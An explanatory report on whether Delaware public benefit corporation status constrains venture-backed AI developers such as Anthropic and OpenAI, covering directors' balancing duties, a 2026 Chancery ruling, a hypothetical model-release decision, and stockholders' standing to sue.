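# Whether public benefit corporation status constrains AI companies backed by venture investors

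## What a public benefit corporation is and which AI companies are one

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter, or founding document, names a benefit to people other than its owners. Its directors must weigh that benefit alongside the owners' financial interests. Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, created the form in 2013. Two leading AI developers now use it: Anthropic, maker of the Claude models, and OpenAI, maker of ChatGPT. Both have raised tens of billions of dollars from investors who want a return. *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy* (Chen and Mezzanotti, 2026), a study of venture investment in PBCs, reports that in June 2026 Anthropic was worth $965 billion and OpenAI $840 billion. Lawyers, investors and critics disagree about whether the form changes what these companies do, especially when a safety decision would cost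 them a lot of money.

### Companies, boards and stockholders

Stockholders own a corporation but do not run it. A share normally carries a claim on the profits and a vote, which stockholders use to elect a board of directors. The board hires and fires the chief executive and makes or approves the largest decisions, such as whether to sell the company or issue new stock. At an AI company, it may also make the final decision on releasing a model. The board must act within the charter (in Delaware, the certificate of incorporation), which sets out the company's purpose, its classes of shares and the votes each class carries.

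Directors control other people's property, so the law gives them a fiduciary duty to act with care and loyalty in someone else's interests. In an ordinary company, as Chen and Mezzanotti describe it, directors owe that duty solely to the shareholders, and the usual reading is that they should maximize the value of the shares, a norm called shareholder primacy. Legal scholars have long disputed how much of this norm is strict law and how much is business custom.

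The norm constrains directors most when a company is for sale. In *Revlon*, a 1986 takeover case, Delaware's Supreme Court defined directors' duties in terms of profit alone, according to the Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law* (2025), a yearly survey from New York University's law school. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, uses the sale of Twitter to Elon Musk as an example in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by the Twitter directors' advisers that, in his view, refusing it would have breached the directors' duty even if they had thought Musk the wrong man to police public debate.

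Directors of an ordinary corporation have more freedom when the company is not being sold. *AI Governance*, an essay from the venture firm Variant, argues that they cannot legally put a mission ahead of returns, and uses Craigslist as its example. The founders of that classified-ads site adopted a "poison pill", a plan that would dilute an unwelcome stockholder's stake, to stop eBay from turning the site into a moneymaker. In 2010 Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate disputes, struck the plan down, largely because the founders did not tie it to any benefit for stockholders. A board that can give a plausible commercial reason for caution, such as avoiding a scandal or keeping customers, has far more room than the Craigslist case suggests.

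In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a stockholder argued that the directors of Meta, which owns Facebook and develops AI, should consider the wider economic interests of investors who also own many other companies. The Court of Chancery applied the narrower default rule that directors answer to stockholders as owners of Meta. According to the Grunin Center's reading of the opinion, the court added that Meta could have chosen a different legal form, or written different terms into its charter, if it had wanted its directors to consider those wider interests.

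### What the status adds

Variant's essay describes a PBC as an ordinary for-profit company with three changes. The charter names a public benefit, the directors have to weigh it, and the company must give its stockholders a written report on its progress toward that benefit at least every two years. Stockholders still own the company and can sell their shares at a profit.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) can pursue a very wide range of benefits. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter defines a public benefit as a positive effect, or a reduction of negative effects, on people, communities or interests other than stockholders in their capacity as stockholders. Its long list of examples includes artistic, religious, scientific and technological benefits. Preventing an AI disaster would clearly qualify, as does providing healthy fast food, the purpose of one medium-sized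 chain among Chen and Mezzanotti's examples. A PBC must state its status in the heading of its charter and on any stock certificate, so an investor is unlikely to buy in without notice. However, the law does not specify how much weight the company must give the benefit against stockholders' financial interests, and Chen and Mezzanotti conclude that nothing guarantees a PBC will operate differently from a standard company in practice.

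People often confuse public benefit corporations (PBCs) with nonprofits. A PBC has stockholders and can pay them profits, while a nonprofit has no stockholders and may not pay out its surplus to owners. Nonprofits in the United States are also usually exempt from tax and must make public filings in exchange. PBCs make no such filings. For example, OpenAI, which was founded as a nonprofit, sent the tax authority mission statements over the years. When a reader asked the programmer Simon Willison for the equivalent from Anthropic, a PBC, Willison (2026) found none. He did find copies of Anthropic's charter, which Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained from the State of Delaware and shared online.

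PBCs are also confused with "B Corps." The Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law* (2026) explains that a benefit corporation is a legal form under state law, while a B Corp is any business that B Lab, a nonprofit, has certified as meeting its social and environmental standards. A company can be either one without being the other. The letters "PBC" after a company's name therefore don't imply any outside inspection. CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* notes that the law requires no independent audit of whether a company keeps to its mission.

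The legal form is easy to confuse with B Corp certification because B Lab created both. B Lab designed the legal form, according to the Democracy Collaborative's *To Be or Not to Be a Nonprofit?*, and then lobbied state legislatures to adopt it. Maryland did so first, in 2010. Delaware followed in 2013, but called the form a "public benefit corporation", while most states call it a "benefit corporation". Engadget's *Why OpenAI is trying to untangle its 'bespoke' corporate structure* attributes some of the confusion to this difference in names. Chen and Mezzanotti count nearly 40 states with some version of the form by 2024. The Grunin Center counts 41 states and the District of Columbia for that year, and 42 states in its latest edition, which leaves eight without the form, including Michigan and North Carolina.

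Delaware's version matters most here because most venture-backed start-ups incorporate there. Chen and Mezzanotti cite a finding that 77% of start-ups that first raised venture money between 1995 and 2020 had incorporated in the state. They identified more than 6,000 Delaware PBCs by the end of 2024, about 1% of the corporations formed there since 2013. New PBC formations rose until 2020 and then slipped. Nobody has a reliable national total. The Grunin Center could confirm close to 7,000 benefit corporations from the records of 13 jurisdictions, but Delaware publishes no usable list, and only about 1,000 of the roughly 3,000 in Colorado were in good standing.

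Few PBCs trade on a stock exchange. Those that do include the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software firm Veeva, which became a PBC in 2021, eight years after it listed. All three are far smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI, so we can learn little from them about how well the PBC form works when hundreds of billions of dollars are at stake.

### Where the money comes from

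A venture capital fund invests money from its limited partners (pension funds, university endowments, wealthy families) in young companies. The fund's managers choose the companies and buy stakes in stages, called rounds. A start-up gets a modest sum first and, if it makes progress, a larger one later at a higher share price. A company that still spends more than it earns must therefore stay attractive to its next investors. Venture investors usually take preferred stock, a class of shares with priority in payouts and special voting rights. They make most of their profit only at the "exit", when another company buys the start-up or it lists its shares on an exchange. The shoe company Allbirds, a PBC, followed the standard path, raising $78 million over five rounds before listing in 2021. Because returns depend on exits, Chen and Mezzanotti argue, venture investors are highly sensitive to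 any feature of a company's governance that might lower the company's value or put off later investors.

AI has stretched this model. Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors* reports that Flapping Airplanes, a lab with no near-term plan to make money, raised $180 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion. Safe Superintelligence, which a co-founder of OpenAI started in 2024, had raised $3 billion. The most valuable AI companies get much of their money from large technology companies as well as funds. Exits are growing too. Anthropic published the prospectus for its stock-market listing in October 2026, and the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) put the expected proceeds at about $100 billion.

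OpenAI openly gave investors as one reason for choosing the form. In *Why OpenAI’s Structure Must Evolve To Advance Our Mission*, its proposal of December 2024, it said that becoming a PBC would let it raise capital on "conventional terms". Its earlier structure had capped what investors could earn. PBC status therefore made OpenAI more like an ordinary company in some ways, even though it carries extra obligations. For a start-up that would otherwise have been a standard corporation, the status only adds obligations.

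### Which AI developers have the status

The table lists the legal form of the main developers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, recorded most of these forms in its AI Safety Index. The wording for Anthropic and OpenAI comes from their charters, as CNA quotes them.

| Developer | Legal form and state | Adopted | Stated benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | PBC, Delaware | 2021, at founding | To develop and maintain advanced AI "responsibly" and "for the long term benefit of humanity" (charter as amended in May 2026) |
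| OpenAI Group | PBC, Delaware, under a nonprofit foundation | October 2025 | To "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", including through research |
| Inflection AI | PBC | By March 2023 | AI that improves "human well-being and productivity" and respects individual freedoms |
| Thinking Machines Lab | PBC | 2025, at launch | Announced aim, not charter text: more accessible, understandable and customizable AI |
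| xAI | Nevada benefit corporation until May 2024, then an ordinary for-profit | April 2023 | While it had the status: a "material positive impact on society and the environment" |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, an ordinary corporation | – | Published mission, not a legal purpose: to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity" |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation | – | – |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud | For-profit companies, China | – | – |

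Inflection, which makes a chatbot named Pi, shows the form at its most hopeful. In its launch announcement Suleyman, Hoffman and Simonyan (2023), in *An Inflection point*, presented the status as a legal obligation to balance the interests of stockholders, of people the company affects and of the public, though they called it only "a modest step in the right direction". The company's backers, CTech reported, included Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia. Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, also took the form, according to eWeek. By May 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was calling PBCs the standard structure for laboratories like his, and he named Anthropic and xAI as examples. (xAI had in fact dropped the status a year earlier.)

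The stated benefits are vague enough to support opposite decisions. The purpose in Anthropic's first charter, from 2021, included the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", which the company soon replaced with the long-term benefit of humanity. "Responsibly" and "long term" lean towards caution, but a board could cite either version to release a model early because it believes the model will speed up medical research, or to delay it because it fears misuse. OpenAI's purpose concerns artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, and is no more specific about how to achieve it. In its prospectus, Anthropic uses the term "Company Purpose" 42 times, by the Los Angeles Times' count, and also warns investors that it may not achieve that purpose.

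Google DeepMind's mission is worded almost the same as Anthropic's purpose, but it has no legal force. Neither did "Don't Be Evil", the motto Google included in its 2004 prospectus. If public benefit corporation status matters, it is because of which document states the purpose and who can act on it. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, doubts that even this makes much difference. She compares Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic, which each have a different structure, and concludes that all three put money first when it conflicts with their mission.

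### Permission and compulsion

Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell, told Boston 25 News that the real test of public benefit corporation status comes when the public benefit "becomes costly". For example, suppose a company has finished a model that would bring in several billion dollars in its first year, but its own tests suggest that the model could help an amateur attack a power grid. Fixing the problem would take six months, and a competitor is about to release something similar.

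Does PBC status let directors delay releasing a model, and give up the revenue, for the sake of people who own no stock without breaching their duty to stockholders? An ordinary board can already delay a release for business reasons. Meta is not a PBC, but its directors could hold back the same model and cite the risk of lawsuits, regulatory action and damage to the company's reputation. PBC status adds something only when the commercial case for waiting is weak, or when the directors don't want to pretend there is one.

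Public benefit corporation status permits directors to put safety first and delay a release, which protects a cautious board from its investors. That permission has no effect when the directors are as eager to release as the investors are. The status then constrains the company only if its named public benefit, or someone entitled to enforce it, can stop the release. OpenAI and Anthropic have each added control arrangements that may bind them where the status does not. OpenAI has a nonprofit parent, and Anthropic has a trust that elects directors.

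## What Delaware law requires of directors when they decide on a release

Two short sections of Delaware's corporation law, 362 and 365, give directors permission to put safety first and impose any duty that goes with it. Neither mentions products, releases or safety. The same rules apply when a board decides whether to release a model that could help an amateur attack a power grid as when it makes an ordinary business decision, such as where to open a restaurant.

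For thirteen years no Delaware court explained what those sentences require of directors. CNA reports that in 2017 the online marketplace Etsy gave this uncertainty as one reason for not becoming a PBC. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, by Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, dates the first ruling on the subject to July 29, 2026. That ruling concerned emergency financing for a student lender, so applying it to an AI release takes some inference.

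### Three interests and no weights

Under section 362(a) of the Delaware Code, a PBC must operate "in a responsible and sustainable manner", and its managers must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the charter. Section 365(a) assigns this balancing to the board in almost the same words. Both sections use "shall", the usual word for imposing a duty in a statute.

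The statute does not list the people whom a company might materially affect. *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)* (Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo, 2020), a guide for practising lawyers, gives employees, creditors, customers and suppliers as examples. An AI company's conduct plainly affects the businesses that build products on its models. It might also affect a town that loses its electricity because an attacker used one of those models. The company could argue that the attacker caused the damage and its own conduct did not, but nothing in the statute's wording limits the group to people who deal with the company.

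Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo suspect that this group is too broad to hold directors to account. They have more confidence in the benefit named in the charter, because it is easier to check whether directors are pursuing it, and they advise companies to choose a benefit narrower than the statute's general language. Their example is a company that provides nutritious meals to schoolchildren. Benefits to humanity can't be counted the way meals can, so the part of the requirement that these lawyers rely on most is weak at Anthropic and OpenAI.

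Section 365(a) does not rank or weight the three interests. A board that cares mostly about returns and a little about safety is balancing, and so is a board with the opposite priorities. Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo suggest that directors aim for a competitive return to stockholders, a net positive effect on society and the environment, and a net positive effect on the benefit in the charter. This would set a minimum for each interest, but the statute contains no such minimums.

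Directors most clearly breach their duty when they give one of the three interests no weight. According to Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo, a stockholder could allege that the directors had stopped pursuing one of the interests, or were pursuing it so feebly that they were consciously disregarding it. A stockholder could also allege that they had pursued all three but made a trade-off that no rational person would make. Otherwise, the board may decide how to balance the interests. A company can limit this discretion in its charter, as OpenAI did by requiring its board to consider only the mission on safety and security questions.

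It is also unclear whether directors must strike a balance in every decision. Section 365(a) covers how they manage the company's "business and affairs", which might let a board offset a risky release with safety research it funds elsewhere. But Section 365(b) refers to individual decisions that involve the balancing requirement.

### The test a decision has to pass

Under section 365(b), directors owe no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or in how the company behaves. They must weigh the interests of the town that might lose its power, but they owe that duty to the company and its stockholders. The town might sue the company for negligence, but only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue the directors for balancing badly.

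The same subsection gives directors a safe harbor. A director satisfies his or her fiduciary duties if the decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

Nathan Cook, a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, applied these conditions for the first time in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (Cook, 2026). The case concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. In January 2025, MPower needed cash quickly because its loan agreements required it to hold at least $17 million by the end of the month. Two investment funds that owned about a quarter of its stock and had lent it nearly $109 million offered another $20 million. In return, they could convert their existing loans into shares at $2.25 each, down from the 2021 price of $15.50, which would raise their combined stake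 to nearly 85%.

A committee of three directors hired its own lawyers and financial adviser, looked for a better offer and approved the deal in March 2025. Stockholders who together owned more than half the company had objected and asked for a vote, but they never got one. A group with nearly 30% of the common stock sued, and Cook dismissed the case.

The stockholders conceded that the committee members were disinterested, so Cook turned to whether they were informed. The statute doesn't define "informed," but its ordinary legal meaning requires directors to gather all the material information reasonably available before they decide. Cook reasoned that a PBC's directors must do so for all three interests. The complaint was insufficient because it addressed only the search for a better price, which concerned the stockholders' money, and alleged nothing about what the committee knew of the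 other two interests.

A stockholder who challenges a model's release on the ground that the directors were uninformed would probably have to show gross negligence, which in Delaware corporate law is close to recklessness. Gross negligence is the usual standard outside sales of control, and releasing a model is not a sale of control. Cook left open what standard applies to those sales, where a court might ask whether the directors' efforts were reasonable.

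A director is not disinterested if he or she has a personal financial stake in the outcome or would get a benefit that other stockholders would not. Under Section 365(c), owning stock in a PBC does not by itself create a conflict for a director unless it would in an ordinary corporation. A founder on an AI company's board may own stock worth billions of dollars. If a release pushes up the share price, the founder gains along with every other stockholder, and the law treats the founder as disinterested.

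Cook equated the remaining condition, about sound judgment, with the existing legal concept of waste. To commit waste, a company would "literally have to get nothing whatsoever for what it gave", and MPower got cash it badly needed. Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo had earlier described the condition as requiring the decision to have a rational purpose, which sounds a little more demanding. Waste is an awkward test for a dangerous release because it concerns what the company gives and gets, while the harm falls on other people. Almost any release that earns money would pass. But the MPower stockholders had not argued waste, and a judge faced with a reckless release might read the condition more broadly.

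The ruling also protects investors. The stockholders accused the two funds of helping the committee breach its duties. Cook dismissed that claim as well, because directors who meet the conditions of section 365(b) have not breached any duty, so there was no breach for the funds to assist. If an AI company's backers pressed its board for an early release and the board met the same conditions, a similar claim against the backers would fail.

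### How an ordinary board compares

Directors of an ordinary corporation have very similar protection under the business judgment rule, by which courts do not second-guess a board decision that is informed, disinterested and rational. As Chandler (2010) described the rule in *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, the Craigslist case, a judge starts by presuming that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that they were serving the company. The judge will leave a decision alone if any rational business purpose can explain it. A stockholder can defeat the presumption by proving that most of the directors had a personal interest, were not fully informed or acted in bad faith. The directors must then prove that what they did was entirely fair.

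These conditions are close to those in section 365(b), which Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo call a statutory business judgment rule. PBC status therefore has little effect on how closely a court examines an everyday decision, but it does change the aims that directors may pursue.

Craigslist ran nearly all its classified ads for free, charging only for job ads in some cities and apartment listings in New York. eBay owned 28.4% of it, and Craig Newmark, the founder, and James Buckmaster, the chief executive, owned the rest. After eBay launched a competing site in 2007, the two men adopted a poison pill, issued new shares that cut eBay's stake to 24.9%, and changed the board elections so that eBay could no longer choose a director on its own. Chancellor Chandler cancelled the poison pill and the share issue but allowed the change to board elections.

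eBay was suing over these measures, and the free ads themselves were not on trial. Chandler even wrote that, under the business judgment rule, the court would not question a rational judgment that higher wages, charitable gifts or a particular company culture would eventually benefit stockholders. He judged the poison pill by a stricter test, which courts use for takeover defenses, and under that test the two men had to justify it. They argued that they were protecting Craigslist's culture of public service from whoever might control the company after their deaths. Chandler replied that directors of a for-profit corporation must promote its value for stockholders: "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that."

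If Craigslist had been a PBC with community service in its charter, Newmark and Buckmaster would have had an answer to that objection, but they might still have lost. Chandler found that their real motive was to punish eBay for competing, and that the pill did little to protect the culture, since the two controlled the company as long as they kept their shares. PBC status lets directors pursue a public purpose, but they must actually be acting for that purpose.

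### When the company is for sale

The two kinds of company differ most when someone is buying control. *Revlon in Review* (Terrell, 2024) explains that the 1986 *Revlon* decision applies once a corporation is for sale or its break-up is inevitable. The directors' role then changes "from defenders of the corporate bastion to auctioneers", and they must seek the highest price for the stockholders. They cannot choose a lower bidder even if it would treat employees or the public better.

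MPower's deal would have given the two funds control, which raised the question of whether this duty binds a PBC. Earlier judges had often conflated the standard of conduct, which is what directors ought to do, with the standard of review, which is how strictly a court checks whether they did it. Cook separated the two and concluded that a duty to get the best price cannot be the standard of conduct for directors whom the statute requires to balance other interests against price. A court might still review the sale of a PBC more strictly than an everyday decision, by asking whether the directors' balancing was reasonable. Cook did not decide whether it should, because the stockholders' case failed either way.

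Suppose two companies bid for an AI developer, and the higher bidder plans to close the safety team and publish the models for anyone to download. An ordinary corporation's board that had decided to sell would have to take the higher bid. After Cook's ruling, a PBC's board can take the lower one, provided it studies both bids properly and its members have nothing personal to gain from the choice. The ruling came from a trial court, so Delaware's Supreme Court could still disagree.

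In MPower, the first use of this freedom did not obviously serve the public benefit. The stockholders argued about dilution and price, and no one's case depended on whether the deal was good for students. The investors who gained control had set most of the terms. Freedom from the best-price duty protects a board that accepts a poor price for the sake of its mission, but it can also protect one that does so because the company is short of money.

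| Decision | Ordinary corporation | PBC |
|---|---|---|
| Delay a release for a plausible commercial reason | Lawful | Lawful |
| Delay a release while expecting that stockholders will never benefit | Open to challenge, on the reasoning in the Craigslist case | Lawful if the board gave stockholders' interests some weight |
| Release a profitable model without considering harm to outsiders | Usually lawful, unless the harm would rebound on the company or the release breaks the law | Breach of the balancing requirement, but hard to prove |
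| Sell control to a lower bidder with better safety practices | Breach of the duty to seek the best price | Lawful if the board is informed and disinterested |

### Delaying a model at a cost of $2 billion

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, according to The Tech Portal. That is about $7.8 billion every six weeks. In a hypothetical case, a PBC of this size has finished a model, and waiting six weeks to release it would cost a quarter of the revenue for that period, or about $2 billion. The company's testers report that the model gives an amateur real help in attacking a power grid. The directors read the test results and an estimate of the lost sales, ask which customers would suffer from the wait, and vote to hold the model back while engineers build better safeguards.

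A stockholder who sued over the $2 billion would be challenging directors who were informed and disinterested, since the delay would also cost them money through any stock they own. In return for the $2 billion, the company got a safer product and a lower risk of lawsuits. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and its later stock-market listing valued it at about $1.1 trillion, so a $2 billion loss would have been about 0.2% of its value. A court would probably not call the delay waste.

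The suit would also fail against an ordinary corporation, because avoiding a disaster is a rational business purpose and a judge would not examine the decision beyond that. At most, PBC status may make the directors less nervous about voting for the delay.

PBC status starts to matter if the commercial case for waiting is weaker. For example, a competitor may have already released an equally dangerous model without any scandal, and the directors may record in their minutes that they expect the delay to lose customers for good but are waiting because they don't want to add to the danger. An ordinary board that wrote this down would be repeating the Craigslist directors' mistake of openly rejecting stockholders' financial interests. It would face less risk than they did, because a judge would review the decision under the lenient business judgment rule and might find a business purpose that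 the directors had failed to mention. A PBC's board would not need a business purpose to justify the delay.

Even a PBC's board cannot ignore stockholders' financial interests, which are one of the three interests it must balance. Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo include directors who have given up on stockholder returns among their examples of a failure to balance. A board that kept every model off the market for years without asking how the company would survive would be vulnerable to a claim that it had failed to balance these interests, but a six-week delay is far less extreme.

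Anthropic warned investors in its listing documents that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests, even in the long term, and that lower the value of its stock, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. CNA found a similar warning that the board may not resolve conflicts among the three interests in stockholders' favor.

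The delay could be open to challenge if the facts were different. The directors might have voted based on a rumor, without seeing any test results or asking what the delay would cost. One of them might own a large stake in the competitor that would gain the customers (though a single conflicted director who stayed out of the vote would probably not invalidate the decision). Or the board might have used safety as a pretext for hurting an investor it disliked, as Chandler found the Craigslist directors had done with culture.

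### Releasing the same model

Now the same directors, with the same test results, vote to release the model immediately. They expect the safeguards to be ready in six weeks and plan to watch for misuse until then. A stockholder who thinks this is reckless sues them for breaching the balancing requirement.

This suit would probably fail too, partly because the directors knew about the hazard. They had read the report, so their decision was informed. Their stockholdings do not give them a conflict of interest. The company earned about $2 billion that it would otherwise have lost, so the release was not waste.

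The directors could also claim that they were serving the public benefit. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) reports that Anthropic's founders believe the company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. On that view, nearly any release that keeps the company ahead helps its mission. The argument may be right, but a court would require only that it be rational, and a stockholder would find it very hard to prove that no sensible person could believe it.

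PBC status could change the outcome if the board never looked at the hazard. Suppose it approved the release after a presentation on sales and competitors, and nobody gave it the safety test results or mentioned people outside the company. In an ordinary corporation, directors need information about outsiders only to the extent that it affects the company's value. Under Cook's reading of section 365(b), a PBC's directors have to inform themselves about all three interests, so a board that considered only sales and competitors would be at risk of losing its protection.

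A stockholder who wanted to challenge a release would still have to obtain the board's papers first and use them to show what was missing. The MPower stockholders argued that the committee had done no balancing, but they first said so in a brief filed after their complaint, and they had never used their legal right to request the company's records. Cook refused to infer from their ignorance that no balancing had happened.

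Directors can also miss a hazard in good faith. Sarah Kreps of Cornell told the Associated Press that people inside the "Silicon Valley bubble" may sincerely believe they are helping humanity and so fail to ask the right questions. If the standard is gross negligence, a court would not hold directors liable for many such failures.

A conflict of interest would remove the protection more directly. A director whose bonus depended on releasing the model by a certain date would gain something that other stockholders would not. So might a director with a personal stake in a supplier that would profit from the release. In the MPower case, where one of the funds had placed two people on the board, Cook noted that being chosen by an investor does not by itself give a director a conflict.

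Ignored warnings are harder to classify. If the head of safety sent the board two memos and the directors left them unread, they were arguably uninformed. If they read the memos but refused to discuss them, a stockholder could argue that they consciously disregarded the people at risk. Cook accepted that a stockholder might be able to show bad faith by alleging that directors "utterly failed to attempt to" balance the three interests. But he added that under section 365(c), a failure to balance does not count as bad faith for purposes of damages unless the directors had a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise. A board that read the memos, discussed them for an hour and voted to go ahead with the release would have done what the statute requires.

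Directors could not defend a release by pointing to its revenue if they knew that another statute or a government order prohibited it. Section 365(b) has no separate condition about legality, but a court would probably hold that no person of sound judgment would approve a release they knew was illegal. Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo list a knowing violation of the law among the acts for which a charter cannot excuse directors from paying damages. The same is true of ordinary corporations, so a law against releasing models with a certain hazard would constrain Meta's board as much as Anthropic's. It would constrain both boards far more tightly than the balancing requirement now constrains Anthropic's.

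### Permission or obligation

Delaware law requires a PBC's directors to balance stockholders' financial interests against other things, but the companies and their advisers tend to describe the status as a freedom. Anthropic writes in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the law "expressly permits" this balancing, and the Harvard forum's account says the form "allows" the board to pursue several interests together. These descriptions are accurate but leave out the requirement. The law firm Wachtell Lipton includes it in a memo that appears in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision on Public Benefit Corporations* (2026), writing that directors "can and must" balance these interests.

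Critics doubt that the "must" constrains directors much. Latsonas (2026), in *The Punctilio of Humanity*, expects PBCs to benefit from the form's good reputation while still putting stockholders first. He interviewed Greg Curtis, who runs the nonprofit that owns stock in the clothing company Patagonia, a PBC. Curtis worried that the form can slip into "greenwashing completely". He argued that a board with several competing aims can nearly always find one that fits what it already wanted to do, and so avoid real scrutiny.

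Latsonas bases part of his case on the absence of court decisions about what balancing requires. Cook's ruling, issued four weeks before he published in late August 2026, established that directors must inform themselves about all three interests. But it left open how much weight they must give to each, so Latsonas's main complaint still holds.

The advice that lawyers now give is the best evidence that the duty has some content. After the MPower ruling, the law firm Akerman told the boards of PBCs to document how they had considered stockholders, other affected people and the public benefit, and to show the balancing in their minutes. An AI company's board that follows this advice needs someone to write a paper on what the model could do to people outside the company. This gives the safety staff a regular reason to present their findings to the directors, who can't later claim that they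 didn't know. That could change some decisions, especially where the directors hadn't thought about a danger.

But a lawyer can also write "the board considered the interests of all affected parties" in the minutes of a meeting that barely discussed them. The MPower committee won without having to produce even minutes like these. When the stockholders complained that there was no record of any balancing, Cook answered that they had to allege facts showing that none had taken place.

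The disagreement is partly about what to expect from a legal duty. Courts enforce the duty of care just as loosely against directors of ordinary corporations, yet those directors still hire advisers and hold long meetings because of it. In Cook's terms, the standard of conduct is demanding even though the standard of review is not. A director who takes the balancing requirement seriously has to consider the power grid before voting and be willing to give it some weight. A director who has done so and still prefers the revenue can vote for the release without breaching the duty.

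For that reason, "only a permission" slightly understates the requirement. Inflection's launch announcement presented the status as a legal obligation to balance, which could easily lead a reader to expect too much. Section 365(c) lets a company strengthen the duty by stating in its charter that a failure to balance counts as bad faith or disloyalty, which would expose directors to damages.

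## Who can enforce the duty

If a board releases a dangerous model without looking at the test results, the people most likely to be harmed cannot sue the directors for failing to balance their interests against those of stockholders. Section 365(b) of the Delaware Code gives them no claim, and section 367 allows only stockholders to sue over balancing. The plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares on the day they sue. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the plaintiffs need only $2 million worth when that is less than 2%.

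Delaware tightened this rule in 2020. Under the earlier text, Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019), holders of at least 2% of the stock could bring a derivative suit, which is a suit on the company's behalf with any damages going to the company. A smaller stockholder might have argued that this left them free to sue in their own name. The current text rules out that argument by applying the minimum to all suits over balancing, including individual and derivative ones.

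Even a shareholder with a large stake can bring a derivative suit only if they owned stock when the board made the disputed decision, because section 327 still applies. Someone who buys shares after a disaster therefore can't sue over the release that caused it. The plaintiff must usually also ask the board to bring the case, or explain why asking would be pointless.

### From $19.3 billion to $2 million

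While Anthropic was private, only the 2% threshold applied. At its May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, 2% of the company was worth about $19.3 billion. The true minimum was probably somewhat lower, because such valuations usually include shares promised to staff but not yet issued, and section 367 counts only outstanding shares. Even so, almost nobody held that much. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that each of the seven co-founders would keep stock worth more than $18 billion after the listing, at $78 a share. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026) puts the number of shares outstanding after the offering at about 13.2 billion. On that count, 2% would have been worth $20.6 billion at $78 a share, so even a co-founder might have needed to join with another shareholder to sue.

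Anthropic then sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each, according to WFTV's *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). At that price, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares, or roughly one in every 550,000. The listing cut the minimum stake by a factor of nearly 10,000. Listing would also lower the minimum at any other PBC worth more than $100 million, the point at which 2% of the company equals $2 million. OpenAI does not plan to list until 2027, so the 2% minimum still applies there. At its $840 billion valuation, a plaintiff would need about $16.8 billion of stock.

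The minimum number of shares plaintiffs need at a listed company depends on the share price on the day of the suit. If a safety scandal halved Anthropic's price, the minimum would rise to about 48,200 shares just as more stockholders became angry enough to sue.

Some of Anthropic's employees can now meet the $2 million ownership threshold for suing. According to Freedom Bunker, they hold options to buy 1.77 billion shares at an average price of $2.91. An employee who holds only options cannot sue, but one with 25,000 options at the average price could turn them into stock for about $73,000 plus tax, and would then own slightly more than $2 million worth. Employees are also more likely than other stockholders to know what the safety tests found. To use that knowledge in court, they would have to risk their jobs and perhaps break a confidentiality agreement.

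A group that campaigns for AI safety could also gain the right to sue by buying stock. It would have to hold some stock before the release it wanted to challenge, and $2 million worth when it sued. It could sell the stock after the case ended, so its costs would be legal fees and any loss if the share price fell in the meantime. Before the listing, no such group could have come close to owning enough stock to sue.

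### Who would want to sue

Stockholders make money when the company does. The six-week delay would cost a company of Anthropic's size about $2 billion in revenue. If the value of its stock fell by the same amount, a stockholder with 2% who sued to force the delay and won would lose about $40 million. While a company is private, any stockholder with a large enough stake to sue alone would face a loss on this scale.

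At a listed company, a plaintiff with $2 million of stock would lose less than $4,000 from the same delay, too little to deter anyone who cares about the outcome. The bigger obstacle is that the plaintiff has almost nothing to gain financially, while a serious lawsuit against a trillion-dollar company could easily cost more than the stake.

Some investors have a financial reason to want caution. If an early release by Anthropic led to an attack that shut down a power grid, a pension fund with a small stake in every large company would lose money on its other shares, possibly more than it gained from the release. A long-term holder might also fear the lawsuits and regulation that would follow a disaster. But few investors have sued to make a company earn less.

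Investors who think the board has been too cautious can also sue under Section 367, because the balancing requirement protects stockholders' financial interests too. JD Supra's *From Algorithms to Altruism*, a law firm's note on xAI, warns that suits over balancing, a risk ordinary corporations don't face, could be costly and distract managers. A board may therefore feel pressure from both sides, and the stockholders who want returns are likely to have more money at stake.

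### The one decided case

The MPower stockholders easily met the 2% minimum because they held nearly 30% of the student lender. But their dispute was about money, and they raised the public benefit only late, as an additional argument.

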